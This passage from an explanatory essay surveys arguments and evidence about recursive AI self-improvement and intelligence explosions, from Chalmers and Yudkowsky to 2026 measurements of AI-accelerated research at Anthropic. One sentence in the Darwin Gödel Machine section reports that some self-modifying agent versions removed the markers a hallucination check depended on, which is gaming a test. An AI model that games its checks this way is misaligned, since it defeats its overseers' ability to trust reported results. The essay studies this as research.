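The third premise is the one that matters for an explosion, and it is meant to fill the first gap in Good's argument. Chalmers supports it with a *proportionality thesis*, which holds that a given gain in a designer's intelligence produces an equal gain in the intelligence of what it can design. The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that exponentially shrinking steps would still reach a limit. Chalmers answered in his 2012 reply to critics, which has the same main title, *The Singularity*, that his definitions already require every step to exceed some fixed minimum. This is correct, but a critic can still doubt that such steps will keep coming, and the proportionality thesis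 is hard to test.

Hanson objected that other sources of growth, such as rising IQ scores and cultural development, would eventually produce vastly greater intelligence anyway. Chalmers replied that a gain of three IQ points a decade adds up to 90 points in 300 years, far less than the gap between people and mice.

The thesis also does not specify a timescale. Chalmers imagines machines that take two years, as they experience it, to design successors that are twice as fast and 10% smarter. Each generation would take half as much calendar time as the last, so infinitely many would fit into four years. Without the gain in speed, ten years would bring five generations, and the last would be about 61% smarter than the original machines.

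Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, focused on how much further improvement an AI gets by using its improved abilities to improve itself. He called this the return on *cognitive reinvestment*. His number k works like the multiplication factor in a nuclear reactor, which is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to.

- If k is below 1, the process fizzles. Suppose ability is the natural logarithm of effort, and an AI starts with 1,000 units of effort. Its ability is 6.908, and adding that back in as extra effort raises it only to 6.915.
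- If k is slightly above 1, AI gradually speeds up the world economy, roughly as Hanson expected.
- If k is well above 1 and the gains come back quickly, the result is a hard takeoff.

The last condition matters as much as the size of k. In the first reactor, in 1942, k was 1.0006 and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes, because a small share of them emerged after a delay. If k had been 1.0006 without counting the delayed neutrons, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky did not claim that AI would behave like uranium, and he doubted that anyone could calculate k for AI. He hoped instead to rule out some growth curves by comparing them with the histories of chess programs, chips and human evolution. Those histories follow several different curves, so analogy alone cannot settle the question.

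Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), proposed a ratio:

rate of improvement = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement. Bostrom expected optimization power to surge once the AI did most of the improving itself. He also thought recalcitrance might be low around the human level, for instance if researchers lacked only one key insight and already had plenty of computing power for the finished system to use.

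The ratio is nearly true by definition, but it helps show what an explosion requires. If optimization power equals the system's intelligence, I, and recalcitrance grows as I^q, then improvement proceeds at a rate of I^(1−q), so the growth exponent p is 1 − q. If recalcitrance stays constant, growth is only exponential. Faster growth requires that improvement get easier as the system gets smarter, or that effort grow faster than intelligence, perhaps because the project buys more computers. Bostrom gave reasons to expect both, but had no way to measure recalcitrance in advance.

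### Objections and replies

In a 2017 essay, François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, disputed the idea that a smarter machine is a correspondingly better designer. He argued that intelligence is always fitted to a particular body and environment, and that most human ability lies outside the brain, in language, books and tools, so a brilliant person raised without civilisation would invent very little. He added that science already improves its own tools, yet has advanced at a roughly steady pace despite exponential growth in the number of scientists.

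Yudkowsky replied that brains matter a great deal even when the environment is the same, since a chimpanzee raised in a human home does not become an engineer. An AI can also start with civilisation's written knowledge, and many copies could work together. This seems a good answer to the claim that environment sets the limit. Chollet's argument is stronger against the idea that a lone machine could think its way to superintelligence without experiments or outside help.

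In a 2024 paper, the philosopher David Thorstad challenged the premise that gains will hold up from one round to the next, arguing in part that good ideas become harder to find. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues had reported in 2020 that doubling the density of computer chips now took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Goetz had made much the same point without figures.

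An 18-fold rise over about 21 doublings means that each doubling took roughly 15% more research than the one before. In the chip example, each doubling makes the engineers twice as fast, but the next doubling requires 15% more research, so it takes about 57% as long. The whole series then takes about 42 months instead of 36. The acceleration would stop only if each doubling took at least twice as much research as the last. Chips may be a poor guide to AI, but evidence that ideas are getting harder to find isn't enough by itself to rule out an explosion.

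Thorstad's argument from bottlenecks is harder to answer, because a step that cannot be sped up sets a minimum time for each generation. Suppose that building factories takes 1.8 of the original 18 months and that no amount of thinking can shorten this. Each doubling then takes at least 1.8 months, so growth cannot keep accelerating, though it could still approach a hundredfold a year. If the fixed part were 9 months, growth would be limited to a factor of about two and a half a year.

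Improving software doesn't require building factories, but it has its own bottlenecks. The discussion of *The AI explosion might never happen*, a LessWrong post, mentions expensive experiments and training runs that last for months. Tom Davidson, a researcher who has modelled takeoff, accepted that both could slow progress but still guessed that superintelligence would follow human-level AI in less than a year. The best reply to Thorstad is that smarter researchers might learn more from each experiment or need fewer of them, though nobody knew how much this could help.

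The economist William Nordhaus tested the assumption that better computing would make the whole economy accelerate. In a study first released in 2015, he looked for signs such as faster productivity growth and a rising share of income going to capital, and concluded that a singularity was not near. An obvious objection is that his data came from before AI could do much research, and that a hard takeoff might give little warning in economic statistics.

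Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, accepted that AI would speed up AI research but denied that self-improvement would begin suddenly in one project. He argued in 2018 that before anyone builds an AI that can improve itself explosively, someone will build a slightly worse one that will already have accelerated research. He defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. Growth in such a takeoff would still be far faster than any in history.

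In 2022 he added that what matters is how long each improvement takes, not whether k > 1, because even weak systems can meet that condition. He predicted that by the time AI doubled the pace of AI research, similar systems would be doing other work worth at least hundreds of billions of dollars a year. His best guess was about $1 trillion.

Soares replied that some abilities arrive together. People didn't evolve separate mental abilities for astrophysics and biotechnology, and they developed both fields within a few centuries. A machine that crossed a similar threshold might gain many kinds of research ability at once, even if its slightly weaker predecessor had been of little use. Christiano's view had some support by then, since programs that wrote mediocre code were already making engineers a little faster.

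The two sides found few short-term predictions on which they clearly disagreed. One was whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave this about 8% and Yudkowsky at least 16%, and AI systems reached it in July 2025. The result favours Yudkowsky, who had given it at least about twice the probability, but it is weak evidence about takeoff because an AI can be surprisingly good at mathematics without any runaway self-improvement.

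## Automated AI research and what the term means in 2025 and 2026

Language models gave programmers a new way to build a program that works on its own methods, as Lenat had wanted. In 2023 Eric Zelikman and colleagues published the Self-Taught Optimizer, or STOP. They began with a short program, the "improver", which takes some code and a way of scoring it, prompts a language model for better versions and returns the best one. Then they ran the improver on its own code. With GPT-4, later improvers beat the first one, even on tasks that had not been used in the process. With the weaker GPT-3.5, the improver got worse on average as it rewrote itself. The language model never changed, so STOP could only find better ways of using it.

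The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues released in 2025, replaces the original Gödel machine's proofs with trials. A coding agent (a language model with tools for editing and running code) changes its own source code, and the new version takes a programming test. The system keeps an archive of working agents and can build on any of them, since a mediocre agent sometimes has an excellent descendant. The language model, the tests and the rule for choosing which agents to build on stay fixed. After 80 rounds, the best agent's score on a set of real software bugs had risen from 20% to 50%. The gains were smaller in a comparison run where the agent making the changes stayed the same, which is some evidence of strong self-improvement. As with Eurisko, the scoring could be gamed. When the researchers scored agents on whether they invented the output of their tools, some versions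 removed the markers that the check relied on.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, also from 2025, did speed up the training of the language model it uses. It has Gemini models propose changes to a program and uses an automatic test to pick the best ones. One result was a better way to divide up the large matrix multiplications used in training Gemini, which made them 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. People still chose the problem, wrote the test and trained the next model. The gain was also small. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) assumes that better software doubles the efficiency of training about every 4.5 months. At that rate, a 1% saving is worth about two days of ordinary progress.

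### From a program to a company

By 2026, people usually used "recursive self-improvement" to describe an AI company whose models write code, run experiments and prepare data for the next models, rather than just a program editing itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) treats it as a property of a whole research system, which may include people. That description also fits the early stages of Yudkowsky's seed AI, in which programmers do most of the work.

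Definitions of recursive self-improvement differ in how much of the work people can do. Ord's is broad enough to include a company where people do almost all of it, so Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, already qualifies. Anthropic's own *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reserves the term for an AI that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and adds that "we are not there yet".

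Critics think the industry has loosened the term. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) objects that it is now tied to how much code AI systems can produce without supervision, and asks what the "self" is supposed to be. The objection has some force, because a computer can often check whether code works, but there is no such test for whether a research question is good. It applies less well to Anthropic's written definition, which is stricter than Yudkowsky's usage. The term becomes loose when people use a figure about code to measure how close a company is to meeting that definition.

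### What a share of code can and cannot measure

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. Anthropic measured this by counting the lines of merged code it could attribute to Claude. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic also reported that the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

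Neither figure measures speed. If a team that used to write 100 lines of code a day still produces 100, and Claude writes 80 of them, the AI share is 80% and output hasn't changed. If the team writes its usual 100 and Claude adds 400, the share is again 80%, but output is five times as high. Anthropic looks more like the second case, since its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines and ignores their quality. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* discusses a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, in which the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic thought the real gain was somewhat lower.

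Coding is also only part of a researcher's job. Say it takes up half of the week and AI makes it eight times faster. The same work then takes 0.5 + 0.5/8 = 0.56 of a week, so the researcher is about 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding would only double the researcher's speed. This is Amdahl's law, and Anthropic has already run into it, because human review of code has become a bottleneck. The calculation may be too pessimistic, since researchers can switch to projects that need a lot of code. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the evaluation group METR, found that an eightfold rise in code implied a gain of more than 2× for researchers in every standard economic model he tried. But he assumed that the new code was as good as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

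Faster researchers don't speed up AI progress by the same factor either, because they still have to wait for chips to run their experiments. Redwood Research guesses that staff would have to work about five times as fast to double the pace of progress. Anthropic estimated that doubling it would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger than the one it had observed. These estimates differ so widely that data on staff productivity can't be used to determine how much AI is accelerating AI progress.

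There is better evidence about which parts of the work AI can do. Anthropic picked 129 moments from real research sessions where a researcher had taken a wrong turn. It gave models the work up to that point and asked for a next step. Another model, which could see how the session ended, then compared the answer with the human's choice. The best model won 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 51% for the best model the previous November. In 127 other cases, where the human had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time. They seem useful for catching mistakes, but they were still well short of good human judgment.

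Whole research projects are harder still. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked AI agents to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and that the models had never seen. With thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, the best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain. This is a single comparison, but it tests whether AI can find a new idea without nearly complete instructions, a step that STOP and AlphaEvolve left to people.

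### Has progress sped up?

The most direct measurement so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

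The estimate relies heavily on an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on Anthropic's version of the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

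If the pace of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2 times the original. AI therefore makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. This is compatible with Anthropic's earlier statement in August, reported by Benzinga (2026), that its research was significantly faster because of AI but probably not yet twice as fast.

The pace of progress has also nearly doubled before, for a different reason. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best scores began improving about 90% faster around April 2024, when developers were starting to train models to reason at length. METR's baseline period starts at about that time, so the new acceleration comes on top of the earlier one. But a new training method can evidently produce an acceleration of this size without AI doing much of the research.

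In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thinks METR's finding means that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". She notes that simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. One doubling can't show whether it does, because good coding tools could raise the pace once and leave it there. Evidence that p is above 1 would have to come from several rounds in which better AI made the next improvement arrive sooner, after allowing for extra chips and staff.

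Burtsev gives a general reason to separate the speed of AI progress from feedback. He defines a reproduction number, R = χa/σ, where a is how much a gain in AI ability could raise later research productivity, χ is the fraction of that gain that survives bottlenecks such as human review, and σ is the rate at which further progress gets harder. Small gains grow from one development cycle to the next if R is above 1 and shrink if R is below 1. In his simplest model, adding money or chips speeds up progress but leaves R unchanged. A company can therefore progress quickly while R is below 1, or R can rise above 1 without anyone noticing at first.

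His model also implies that two companies can have a self-amplifying loop together that neither has alone. If each has R = 0.7 on its own, and improvements at either one also help the other with a strength of 0.4, the combined number is 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1. The resulting explosion would be closer to Hanson's picture than to Yudkowsky's picture of a local takeoff.

### Returns to research effort

Chan and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, consider what would happen after full automation, once AI systems do all the research. They start from an equation that economists use for innovation:

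dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of AI software and E is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers add. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if they often duplicate each other's work, λ is lower. The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. With full automation and a fixed stock of chips, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers, so E grows in proportion to A. Substituting this gives

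dA/dt = cA^(1+λ−β)

where c is a constant. This is the growth equation again, with p = 1 + λ − β. Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β, or in other words if r = λ/β is above 1. This ratio is called the *returns to research effort*. It passes 1 at the same point as p, but the two are otherwise different numbers. (Ord uses the letter r for the exponent that is p here.)

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r from the history of three areas of AI research and got central values between 1.2 and 1.9. Averaging their results gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Chan and colleagues assume that the first doubling of software quality takes 4.5 months, as it does now, and calculate that progress would be ten times faster than today after about 17 months. The table compares this case with three others that have the same first doubling time.

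| λ | β | r | p | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time until progress is ten times faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 76% as long | 17 months |
| 1.00 | 0.72 | 1.39 | 1.28 | 82% as long | 23 months |
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 1.25 | 84% as long | 25 months |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 119% as long | Never |

The case with the highest r is not the fastest, because r determines whether progress accelerates and p determines how sharply.

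The λ of 1.40 is suspiciously high. It implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas economists usually assume that λ is at most 1. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that computing power grew rapidly over the same period as the number of researchers, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from chips. This could explain the high λ, and it would also make the estimates of r too high. Other errors could make them too low, such as leaving out improvements that developers make after a model's initial training. The uncertainty is large, and for two of the three areas the 90% range extends below 1.

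### Chips and time

The equation leaves out the computing power that experiments need. If discoveries made with small models often fail with large ones, researchers have to test ideas near the scale of the largest training runs. Those runs keep growing, and a million AI researchers sharing a fixed stock of chips would spend most of their time waiting. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu found in 2025 that a software intelligence explosion isn't possible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest runs. More efficient algorithms would not remove the problem, since they reduce the computing power needed for experiments and training runs by the same factor. However, researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small tests, and better researchers might improve these predictions. Whether experiments must be near the scale of the largest runs seems the most important open question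 about the software loop, and more data from inside the companies could help answer it.

Davidson and Tom Houlden addressed such uncertainties in 2025 by running a model many times with different guesses for r, for the initial speed-up from automation and for how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. They put the chance of fitting more than three years of AI progress into one year at about 60%, and more than ten years at about 20%. These percentages largely reflect the guesses that went in. In later work on software and hardware together, Davidson and colleagues found that an explosion could happen even if some tasks are hard to automate, as long as automation of the rest advances quickly enough. Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* (2024) and the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* (2025) are detailed scenarios built on the same loop. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI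 R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, judges METR's finding to be several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

A smooth equation also assumes that each improvement immediately helps with the next. In the 17-month projection, software quality ends up doubling about every two weeks. But large training runs can take three months or more, and if every improvement had to wait for one, each new model would have to be about a hundred times better than the last to keep pace with the projection. Developers would need to shorten the runs or get most of their gains without training a new model from scratch.

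A minimum generation time rules out infinite growth. Ord proves that a generation time shrinking towards zero isn't always enough to allow it, because the times must shrink fast enough for infinitely many generations to fit into a finite period. Suppose the first generation takes 12 months. If each later generation takes half as long as the one before, all of them together take 24 months. If the later ones instead take 6, 4, 3, 2.4 months and so on (12 divided by the number of the generation), the total has no limit and growth never becomes infinite. When the times do shrink fast enough, a fixed improvement per generation is sufficient for infinite growth.

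Since a minimum generation time seems very likely, Ord expects any explosion to pass through stages. Growth would accelerate while AI replaced slow human steps, then settle into a much faster exponential, and finally level off as the possible improvements ran out. This could still be dangerous, because if AI made research ten times faster without otherwise changing the shape of the curve, a decade of progress would happen every year.

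### What researchers expect

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea of recursive self-improvement, but 16 of the interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth. Participants mentioned computing power most often as a possible limit, in 11 interviews. Fifteen distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and many of these expected coming up with ideas to be harder to automate.

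Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. One participant with company experience attributed the difference to having seen earlier objections fail first-hand. More sceptical participants pointed out that companies have investors to impress. Both explanations are plausible, and the interviews can't show which is right. The sample also isn't representative. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and recruited ten of the 25 participants through professional contacts and recommendations. They defined an intelligence explosion to participants as a process that produces exponential growth and eventually needs no human help. This definition doesn't require the growth rate to rise.

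In late 2023, the research group AI Impacts ran a much larger survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. It asked some of them directly about the argument that, once AI does nearly all research and development, feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. A little over half said the argument had about an even chance or better of being broadly right, compared with half in a 2016 survey that asked the same question. Only about one in eleven called it quite likely. Both surveys came before AI wrote most of the code at any leading laboratory.
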